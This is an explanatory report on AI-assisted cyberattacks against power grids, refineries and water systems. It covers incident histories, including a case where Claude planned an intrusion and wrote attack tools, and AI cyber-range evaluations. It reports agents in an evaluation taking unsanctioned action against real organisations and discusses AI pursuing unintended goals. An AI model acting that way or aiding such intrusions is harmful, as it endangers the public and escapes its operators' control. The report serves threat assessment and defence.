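# AI-Enabled Cyber and Physical Attacks on Refineries and Power Grids: Assessing the Threat and Defending Against It

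## The scenario and the systems it concerns

Computers open and close the switches that route electricity through power grids, and they set the valves, pumps and furnaces that turn crude oil into fuel at refineries. Anyone who takes control of those computers may be able to interrupt supply or, with more skill, damage equipment. States and criminals have attacked energy companies through their networks for well over a decade. The newer worry is that artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of an attacker's work. This report considers a scenario in which AI systems, directed by humans or acting on their own, help disrupt power grids and oil refineries at the same time, possibly while saboteurs attack some of the same sites in person.

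### The threat model

Security analysts call a description like this a threat model once it specifies an actor, a capability, a target, a path to harm and the scale of that harm. Separating these five elements is useful because any one can be missing. For example, a government with excellent hackers may see no gain in an attack, and a gang willing to extort a refinery may have no one who understands how refineries work.

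The most likely actors are states. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts China, Russia and Iran behind 39 of 62 attributed cyberattacks on the energy sector. The count comes from a database of politically motivated incidents, so it largely leaves out plain extortion, which is a common motive. States that are able to carry out such an attack may also be unwilling to. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, argued that foreign governments expect the US to respond to such an attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. Partly for that reason, the experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate strike. The possible actors also include an AI agent following a course of action that nobody asked for.

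An attacker has to get into computer networks, understand the machinery behind them, and be organised enough to do this in many places at once. Analysts use the word "uplift" for the extra ability an attacker gains from an AI system.

The targets are the power grid and refineries, which depend on each other. Refineries need electricity, and the diesel in backup generators and repair trucks comes from refineries. An attack can cause harm by sending false commands or false readings to the machinery, or by leaving operators unable to see what their plant is doing, so that they shut it down as a precaution. A joint attack combines a cyberattack and a physical attack, timed to reinforce each other. The scale ranges from one refinery out of action for a few days to the case in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a blackout of about 100 million people for roughly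 a week.

### How a power grid works

In most power plants, steam, gas or falling water spins a turbine, which drives a generator that produces electricity. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists three steps in delivering that electricity: transmission, substation and distribution.

Transmission lines carry electricity over long distances at high voltage because this reduces the power lost as heat. The power a line carries is its voltage multiplied by its current, but the power it loses as heat grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. *Electricity grid*, an archived explainer, gives a range of 138,000 to 765,000 volts for US transmission lines, against 120 or 240 volts in a house. Substations connect transmission lines to the distribution lines that carry electricity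 to customers. They contain transformers, which raise or lower the voltage, and circuit breakers, which are switches strong enough to interrupt the current of a whole line.

By CSIS's count, the US power system has more than 7,300 power plants and over 600,000 miles of high-voltage line. Thousands of separate utilities run it across three large interconnections. All the generators within an interconnection turn in sync, so a disturbance in one place affects the whole interconnection.

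Power lines don't store electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. The grid's frequency (60 cycles a second in North America, 50 in Europe) shows how closely they match. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; with too much supply, it rises. Operators in control rooms watch frequency, voltages and line loadings, and adjust generation to keep the balance. They use a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from distant sites and carries commands back. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples of the interval at which a control centre might poll its field equipment.

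Equipment often fails, so operators follow a rule called N-1 security, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single major component. If a line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which must have enough spare capacity to carry it. Several losses at once can exceed that margin and start a cascading failure, a chain of outages in which each one overloads or destabilises what remains. Most power plants need electricity to start, so after a complete collapse operators must begin with a black start, using generators that need no outside power, and then rebuild the grid piece by piece.

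NIST describes how a cascade could begin with just a communications fault. A utility can no longer monitor or control part of its network, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads, causing blackouts over a wide area. NIST lists refineries among the facilities at the end of that chain, along with water treatment facilities and pipelines.

### How a refinery works

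A refinery separates crude oil into its parts, converts the less useful parts into more useful ones, then cleans and blends them. Crude arrives by pipeline or ship and waits in tanks. After washing out the salt, the plant heats the oil in a furnace to around 350 °C and feeds it into the crude unit, a tall distillation column. Most of the oil enters as vapour, which cools as it rises, so different components condense at different heights. The lightest gases and naphtha leave near the top, kerosene and diesel come off in the middle, and a heavy residue collects at the bottom. A second column distils the residue under vacuum, which lets it boil at a temperature low enough not to break it down.

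Other units then change the molecules themselves. Crackers break heavy molecules into lighter ones, using a catalyst and, in some designs, high-pressure hydrogen. Reformers turn naphtha into high-octane petrol components. Hydrotreaters use hydrogen to remove sulphur. Blending combines the streams into finished petrol, diesel and jet fuel, which go to storage tanks until they leave by pipeline, ship or truck.

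A refinery's units run day and night, often for years between major maintenance shutdowns. The units feed one another, so when one stops, those upstream and downstream have to slow down, divert material to tanks or stop as well. They also share steam, cooling water, compressed air, hydrogen and electricity. A flare, the flame at the top of a stack, burns off gas that the plant has to release quickly.

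Customers lose electricity within moments of a grid failure, but drivers may not notice a refinery outage until the fuel in storage tanks runs low. But the refinery holds hot, flammable material under pressure, so a loss of control there can kill people on the site, a danger that a substation outage usually does not pose.

### Measure, compute, act

Despite their differences, refineries and power grids both rely on control loops. In each cycle of a loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a correction, and an actuator (such as a valve, motor or breaker) carries it out.

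Take the furnace in front of the crude unit. Suppose the operators want the oil to leave it at 350 °C; that target is the set point. The sensor reads 342 °C, so the error, written *e*, is 8 degrees. A common type of controller computes the signal to the fuel valve from three terms:

signal = P × *e* + I × (the sum of *e* over time) + D × (the rate at which *e* is changing)

Engineers tune the constants P, I and D for each loop. The P term responds to the present error, the I term removes a small error that persists, and the D term damps the response so that the temperature does not overshoot. The valve opens a little, the furnace warms, and the next reading shows a smaller error. Loops can also be nested, with the output of one serving as the set point of the next. According to NIST, loop cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

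The same formula will overheat the furnace if the sensor reads low or someone has raised the set point, even if every component works as designed. NIST's list of possible incidents includes unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, wrong information on operators' screens, and blocked data that leaves operators unable to see or control the plant.

A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps or breakers in a repeating cycle, often does the computing. A refinery links many controllers into a distributed control system, which coordinates the whole site from a central control room. Operators follow the process on screens called human-machine interfaces, where they can also change set points, acknowledge alarms, or switch a loop to manual and position the valve themselves. Together, the controllers, operator screens and links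 that run a plant or network form an industrial control system (ICS).

Two kinds of protective device operate separately from routine control. On the grid, a protective relay disconnects equipment when it detects a dangerous condition, such as the surge of current from a line touching the ground. Relays are programmed locally, so they can trip a breaker without waiting for the control centre. In a refinery, a safety instrumented system brings the process to a safe state when the process exceeds a set limit. It normally has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, so that a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable it too. If the furnace gets too hot, the safety system cuts the fuel regardless of the temperature loop's output.

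Both devices provide safety by stopping production. A tripped line is undamaged but carries no power, and a furnace without fuel makes no diesel. An attacker who only wants an outage may therefore need to do far less than one who wants destruction, since protective equipment takes the plant offline even when it works perfectly. An attacker who wants lasting damage has to get past the protection as well as the controls.

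### Office networks and plant networks

All of this equipment is operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. Information technology (IT) covers office functions such as email, billing and personnel records. Their priorities differ. An office can usually switch off a suspect server and restore it from a backup, but before restarting a controller in the middle of a run, a refinery has to consider what the furnace will do in the meantime. For OT, NIST ranks safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality.

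OT once had little in common with IT. It ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols and was largely isolated. Companies then used standard computers and operating systems to connect their plants to business systems and give staff and suppliers remote access. This was more convenient, but it left OT with what NIST calls "significantly less isolation" from the outside world. NIST began revising its guidance in January 2026 to include lessons learned since the last edition (*Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026).

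CSIS cites an estimate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, that the US grid gains about 60 new vulnerable points a day. This gives a rough idea of how fast exposure is growing, but it doesn't measure the danger, because most entry points don't lead to anything that can operate a breaker. However, an attack can stop the flow of energy without reaching OT. In 2021 ransomware hit the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, a large US fuel carrier, and the company shut down its operations for five days to contain it. The shutdown affected about 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel supply.

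### Three roles for AI

In these attacks, AI can be an assistant to human attackers, an agent that carries out the intrusion itself, or software that the plant's operators already trust. Each role calls for different defences, and evidence about one role is little help in assessing the others.

An AI assistant answers questions, searches for flaws in software and writes code, while people choose the target and carry out each step. How much it helps depends on the user's experience. A novice may gain a great deal of general skill but still be unable to judge whether an answer about a refinery is right, whereas an experienced team mainly saves time. The AI developer's safeguards, such as refusing certain requests or monitoring accounts for misuse, apply directly to this role, at least for models that the developer hosts.

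An agent receives a goal and works towards it with little direction, running tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. This reduces the human labour an attack requires, which matters when there are dozens of target sites. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* covered an assessment from early 2026 that drew a similar distinction between assisting and executing. Nobody had then reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. That spring, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations end to end, the second model to do so. Such tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated network in which evaluators measure attack and defence skills.

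An agent can also go beyond its instructions, so the actor in the threat model may be an agent that isn't helping any human attacker. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

Software that an operator has already trusted with network access and permissions inside a plant can cause harm without a break-in. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes utilities using AI to forecast demand. *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a post on the trade site Energy Central, recounts security specialists discussing how, rather than whether, US grid security rules should accommodate AI in systems that monitor or control the grid. Harm could come from an ordinary error, from corrupted data that leads the software to a bad recommendation, or from a system that pursues something other than what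 its operators intended. A firewall around the plant does little to prevent any of these. The damage depends on what the software is allowed to do without a person's approval and on whether the relays and safety systems work independently of it.

### How the scenario entered AI risk assessment

Concern about cyberattacks on the grid is much older than concern about AI. *Electric grid cyberattack* (Tomes, 2024) combined the two in their present form. The essay, published on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish, set out a structured threat model for attacks on the US grid that would cause more than $100 billion in damage. Tomes thought such attacks highly improbable at the time but argued that the pace of AI progress still warranted urgent attention. A year later, *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* (Ang, 2025), written for BlueDot Impact,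 which runs courses on AI safety, extended the argument to hospitals and water systems.

Institutions took up the subject in 2026. In January, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using Bayesian networks to decide when such threats have become too great. These networks combine uncertain estimates of linked events into an overall probability. In June, a US House committee held a hearing on frontier AI and the resilience of critical infrastructure, where the witnesses included Sandra Joyce, a Google vice president (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). In July, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published Matthew van der Merwe's report on the power grid. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists the report in a series with studies of AI-enabled computer worms and bioterrorism.

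Tomes asked whether the danger deserved attention. Jackson and colleagues and van der Merwe later asked which level of capability, or which size of possible harm, should trigger costly precautions, a question an AI company could act on. Tomes and van der Merwe considered only the electricity grid, so neither estimate covers the simultaneous loss of refineries.

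## Learning from past cyberattacks on energy and water systems

Only a handful of publicly known cyberattacks have interrupted electricity, fuel or water supplies. Most of those interruptions lasted hours, usually because staff could still work the equipment by hand. Attackers have used AI only in the latest cases, mostly to help with computer work that skilled attackers could already do.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

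On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which worked because the lines and transformers were intact. The attackers had also disabled many of the companies' computers, and the control centres were still not fully working two months later.

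A year later attackers switched off a single transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its power supply for a little over an hour, until staff again restored it by hand. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had hoped to do much more than cause a short outage. He thought they had also tried to disable protective relays so that equipment would suffer lasting damage, but had made mistakes that prevented it.

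*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes the 2015 attack as the first in a series of Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid. Another, in October 2022, coincided with missile strikes.

Both recoveries relied on crews who were used to switching equipment manually. A utility that depends more on automation and so has fewer field staff might recover more slowly from the same attack.

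### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

After the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the systems that run the pipeline. The company had stopped pumping because it could not rule out that the ransomware would spread to those systems. Although the pipeline was undamaged, filling stations across the south-eastern US ran out of fuel, partly because drivers who had heard about the shutdown rushed to fill their tanks.

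Fuel already stored near customers limited the disruption, and the federal government relaxed the limits on truck drivers' hours so that trucks could carry more fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. After the five-day shutdown, deliveries took several more days to return to normal because fuel moves through a pipeline at roughly walking pace.

An AI system that is good only at breaking into office networks could help someone stop fuel deliveries in the same way, if the company does not trust the separation between its office and plant networks. A company that can quickly confirm that its OT has not been compromised has less reason to shut down.

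### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security incident response team, likened the attacks to arson because they were purely destructive, though nobody lost electricity or heat.

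The wind and solar farms kept producing power throughout the attack because the equipment the attackers damaged was not needed for generation. A wind or solar farm connects to the grid through a small unstaffed substation, where a device called a remote terminal unit sends readings to the local distribution company and receives its commands. The attackers put these units out of action, so the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. But electricity does not flow through a remote terminal unit, and turbines and solar panels can keep generating without new instructions.

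CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, and in two cases they disabled protective relays. However, analyses indicated that losing the output of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, because the farms together were too small to exhaust its spare capacity. An attack on several times as many sites, or under different grid conditions, could destabilise the grid.

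At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to wipe data from computers across the organisation's network. Security software detected and blocked the attempt, but only at the last moment. Intruders had been exploring the network and stealing credentials between March and July, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same group.

A third part of the campaign became public in August 2026, when CERT Polska (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Here the attackers did stop physical equipment. At about 7 a.m., a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, no customer lost heat or power because the operators responded quickly. At about 7:30, the operators began resetting the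 controllers and reloading the control programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The attackers stayed until after 10. The outage was short, though CERT Polska gives no exact duration.

The plant's staff did not at first realise they had been attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the company blamed an engineer's mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that morning; without them, this one might have been recorded as a maintenance error. The recovery had also erased the controllers' logs, destroying some of the evidence.

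CERT Polska blamed a group that it links to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had attributed the activity with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). CERT Polska also found signs that the attackers had automated some of the destruction, but this alone does not point to AI, because ordinary scripts have long been able to repeat an action at many sites.

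### The British power plant, July 2026

On 22 August 2026, the *Telegraph* reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The UK's energy department confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said that the wider energy system had never been at risk (Irish Times, 2026). The government briefed energy companies two days after the story broke (Reuters, *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*).

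Officials have said little more. The claims that the shutdown lasted four days and that the attackers were linked to Iran both come from the press, and the government has not formally attributed the attack, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. SecurityWeek found that other newspapers relied largely on the *Telegraph*'s reporting, so their stories add little confirmation.

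Ynetnews, also citing the *Telegraph*, reports that staff worked for all four days to restore the plant and that the authorities declined to identify it. Nobody has published what kind of plant it was, what equipment failed or why the repair took so long. The outage did little harm because the plant was small and other generators could make up its output. But four days is long compared with the outages in the other attacks, and the same delay at a site the grid could not easily spare would be more serious.

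### Water systems in the United States, July 2026

Within days of 26 July, water utilities across the US began losing contact with their equipment. MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026) reported that attackers had targeted more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota alone. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they switched off the controls for the well and the treatment plant. The plant still had electricity, but the pumps were receiving no commands to move water. Residents used water stored in the tower, and the city asked them to use less. Staff took manual control of the pump and restored the system within an hour and a half, according to MPR News, or a couple of hours, according to McLaughlin.

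Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost the cellular links that let its water equipment communicate. Crews visited pumping stations and water towers to check that everything was running. Fortune (2026) reported that communications were back by the following afternoon. The city reported no interruption to its water supply.

The FBI and EPA officially confirmed the attacks on 30 July in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, and some had lost pressure or experienced flooding. Untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when pressure is low, so some places told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The effect on each utility depended on whether the affected controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

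According to the notice, at least one organisation found that someone had altered the programs on its controllers at several sites. This is more worrying than the outages because staff quickly notice when a pump stops, but a pump running on altered instructions may look normal for some time. The FBI and EPA also warned that contractors often set up many utilities' networks in a similar way, so a method that works at one customer may work at others.

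Later counts were higher. Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) appeared within a week. At the end of August, SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July. These figures measure different things, and CISA's counts systems that attackers targeted, many of which may have kept working normally. Still, Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. He also knew of victims outside the water sector.

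The attackers' identity is less certain than many headlines suggest. The FBI and EPA notice names no one, and McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that the US government had not officially assigned responsibility. Later that month, CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* stated that the government had blamed Iran for a recent campaign against water systems. The two accounts conflict unless the government's position had changed in between or CyberScoop meant an earlier campaign, such as the attacks on US water systems that EPA (2026) and other agencies had publicly tied to Iranian-affiliated actors in April.

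Researchers outside government have been more definite. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) treats the July attacks as Iranian and months in the making. In November, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed attacks on US water utilities to the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers and listed the UK energy sector among the group's targets, according to *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (ThreatRoundup, 2026). That is consistent with the reports about the British plant, but it does not show that the group shut the plant down. On 4 December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported further activity by a group whose capabilities had grown, according to researchers.

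For someone deciding what to protect, the weakness the attackers used matters more than who they were. McLaughlin found that they had targeted equipment that was open to the internet, where any other group could also find it. Some of it had passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

### The warning about AI-generated scripts

In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for industrial controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) says the attackers were targeting US sites and disguising their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. Energy was among the most targeted sectors, along with water, chemicals, food, manufacturing and commercial facilities. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official quoted by CyberScoop, said it was the first advisory he had seen in which CISA described a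 malicious actor using AI scripts against operational technology.

The agencies call the threat active, but they do not name the attackers or report any outages. They judge that the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing their tools so that they could disrupt operations later.

Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* says that the AI-generated script targeted a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. This is true of PLCs in general, but the August advisory concerns controllers from one manufacturer, and by 30 July the FBI had seen the water attackers tamper only with controllers from another. The agencies do say that attackers are targeting PLCs more widely, so the same people could be behind both campaigns. Neither official document attributes the water outages to AI.

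According to the advisory, AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop working tools of this kind. The agencies don't quantify the reduction. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks gave Axios a plausible explanation: attackers once had to buy the equipment or work through its manuals before they could attack it, and AI can shorten that study. Mueller also had medium confidence that one actor was behind both the British and the American attacks. Nozomi and several other firms that comment on these incidents sell protection for industrial networks, so they have a commercial interest in the threat being taken seriously.

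Garcia pointed out that the agencies recommend familiar defences, such as taking controllers off the internet and tightening access to them. AI lets attackers exploit a known weakness sooner and at more sites, but fixing that weakness stops a script that relies on it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### The Mexican water utility

The clearest account of AI use in an actual intrusion concerns a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations. The company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and Dragos helped analyse those that concerned the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. This evidence is unusually direct, because investigators normally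 see only what an attacker leaves on the victim's machines.

The attacker used two commercial AI products. Anthropic's Claude helped plan the intrusion and wrote and refined the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. In January 2026, after the attacker had broken into the utility's office network, Claude surveyed that network and found a server that linked it to industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no prior interest in operational technology (OT) and little knowledge of it. Claude identified the server's purpose, assessed it as a valuable target and looked for a way through.

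It then made a large automated attempt to guess the server's password, which failed. The attacker took over much of an office network, but Dragos found no evidence that they ever got into the industrial systems, and describes no interruption to the water supply. The headline of Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence.

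According to Dragos, the AI helped the attacker in two ways. First, it sped up the work. Claude wrote the attacker's main tool, a program of about 17,000 lines, and kept improving it as parts failed, so that work which normally takes days or weeks took hours. The techniques were already public. Second, Claude spotted an industrial target. It identified the link to OT within hours of gaining access to the office network, which Dragos says takes considerably longer by hand. Criminals break into many office networks without realising that one of them connects to a plant. If AI points out the connection, an intrusion that began as data theft could turn into an attempt to attack the plant.

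Dragos also concluded that the models had given attackers no new capability specific to industrial systems, and that it had seen no attackers using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. Dragos sells industrial monitoring, so it has little commercial reason to play down the danger, which makes this conclusion more credible. In Monterrey, the attackers failed to get past a password, but Dragos advises that companies need monitoring as well as prevention. That advice deserves more caution because Dragos sells monitoring.

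### People affected and hours lost

| Incident | People affected | Time lost | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power | 1 to 6 hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's supply | Just over 1 hour | Staff switched equipment by hand |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | No count; the line carried about 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel | About 120 hours, then several days of shortages | Stored fuel and road deliveries |
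| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | None | None; remote control lost | Generation did not depend on the damaged devices |
| Large Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | None; nearly 500,000 heat customers at risk | None | Security software blocked the wiping of data |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | None; about 50,000 residents at risk | Brief turbine stoppage, length unpublished | Quick response and backups |
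| Mexican water utility, 2026 | No loss of service reported | None reported | The password attack failed |
| British power plant, 2026 | No loss of supply reported | About 96 hours at the plant, per press reports | The plant was small |
| Braham, Minnesota, 2026 | About 1,700 residents asked to save water | 1.5 to 2 hours | Water tower and manual control |
| Plymouth, Minnesota, 2026 | No loss of supply reported; about 80,000 residents | About a day of automatic control | Crews checked sites in person |

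These outages were far smaller than the worst case in GovAI's study of the US grid, in which about 100 million people lose power for a week, or 16.8 billion person-hours (100 million × 168 hours). The 2015 outage in Ukraine totaled about 3.4 million person-hours (225,000 × 2.5 × 6) if each customer account served 2.5 people and everyone waited the full six hours. The GovAI scenario is therefore roughly 5,000 times larger. Accidents have blacked out tens of millions of people, so a grid can fail on something like that scale, but no attacker is known to have caused a failure that large.

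Nobody knows how many attempts failed unnoticed, or how many stoppages were recorded as faults, as the one at the smaller Polish plant nearly was, so the table can't be used to work out a success rate. The British government confirmed its incident only after a newspaper had reported it. Some capable attackers also have reasons to wait, and their intrusions add no hours to the table until someone uses them. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that gains and keeps access to American infrastructure, possibly for use in a war.

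The harm also depended on what the attackers chose to do. In Poland, they could have used their access to interrupt generation, but they broke the communication equipment instead. The size of past outages is therefore a poor guide to the most damage these groups could do.

Manual operation is the most consistent protection in the record. It worked in Minnesota, even though many towns needed it at once, because each had its own crew and a fairly simple system. A company that runs dozens of sites with one small team would find manual operation harder. The table includes no refineries. The closest known case is the 2017 Triton incident, in which attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. An assessor cannot assume that a refinery's staff could take over by hand as easily as a water operator restarts a pump.

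Commercial AI models have done much of the technical work in a real intrusion into a utility's office network, and attackers have used AI to write tools for industrial controllers. No government has attributed a loss of power, fuel or water to either use of AI. The attacker in the Mexican case used models available in the winter of 2025–26, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Incident reports also tend to appear months after the event, so they will continue to describe older models than the ones attackers can use by the time of publication.

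## Judging what AI systems can do against industrial networks

Controlled tests give a more current picture of AI than incident reports, and testers can count failures as well as successes, but each test covers only part of an attack. To stop a plant through its own controls, an attacker usually has to take over computers on the company's office network, reach and use a controller from there, and then hold the physical process in a harmful state while equipment and staff work to correct it. An assessor can therefore ask whether an AI system can complete each of these three steps.

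Some attacks need only part of this. Colonial Pipeline stopped pumping even though the criminals had reached only its office systems, and the attackers in Minnesota found controllers that were open to the internet. The relevant test results therefore depend on what an attacker would have to do at a particular site.

### Taking over an office network

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. AISI had planted a way into an earlier range, The Last Ones, but did not plant one in Zero Energy.

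The models began with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division and gave them no further help. Despite the range's name, that goal did not involve energy equipment.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

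According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five hours in Constantin's headline are not typical. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. If GPT-6.2 Astra's cost held on real networks, one attempt on each of 30 companies would cost about $5,000, so the price would hardly limit the number of targets.

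Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model that fails a fifth of the time would still have about a 7 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. All the runs also took place on the same network, so they are good evidence of how reliably the model can break into Zero Energy but weaker evidence of how many other companies it could break into.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get the public versions to do. Security software ran on the simulated machines, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also gave the models an unintended head start by letting them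 reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.

Other conditions may have made the test harder. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a working company and often give intruders a way in. AISI also thinks that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve the results.

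The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these caveats. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, offers some evidence on it. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent on evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94 and 51 per cent, so the newer model was barely better at staying hidden. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but concluded that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy despite scoring 94 per cent on Irregular's network attacks, which shows how much a score depends on the test.

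Planners can reasonably assume that an attacker with an unrestricted model can take over a moderately well-secured office network that nobody is watching. The evidence does not support the same assumption about a network with alert staff who can cut an intruder off. Fifteen hours gives such a team plenty of time to act, but many companies have nobody on shift for roughly that long between Friday evening and Saturday morning.

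These abilities have grown quickly. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of task leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold growth in a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain, partly because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and the best models could already do nearly all of them.

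### Reaching and using a controller

AISI also has an OT-focused range called Cooling Tower, which the technology news site The Decoder describes as a simulated attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete the range. It got stuck on the range's IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT.

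By May, a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. This shows that an AI agent could carry a simulated attack all the way through an industrial range, but not that the agent had become better at handling industrial equipment. If IT had been the obstacle in April, better IT skills might account for the whole improvement.

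Ten attempts is a small sample, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even at a success rate of 30 per cent, an attacker who could try five times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In the range, failed attempts had no consequences, because the network was undefended and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off security alerts. On a monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

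AISI does not appear to have published a newer result for Cooling Tower, so it is unclear how either Astra model would do on it. Mythos Preview had got stuck on the IT side, and both Astra models have since taken over a much better protected IT network, so a higher score would not be surprising.

Substation equipment communicates in specialised ways that general cyber tests rarely cover. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks set in digital substations, where protective relays and other devices exchange data over a network. The models had to interpret configuration files in 30 tasks, analyse recordings of network traffic in another 30, and interact with a live device emulated in software in the remaining 21.

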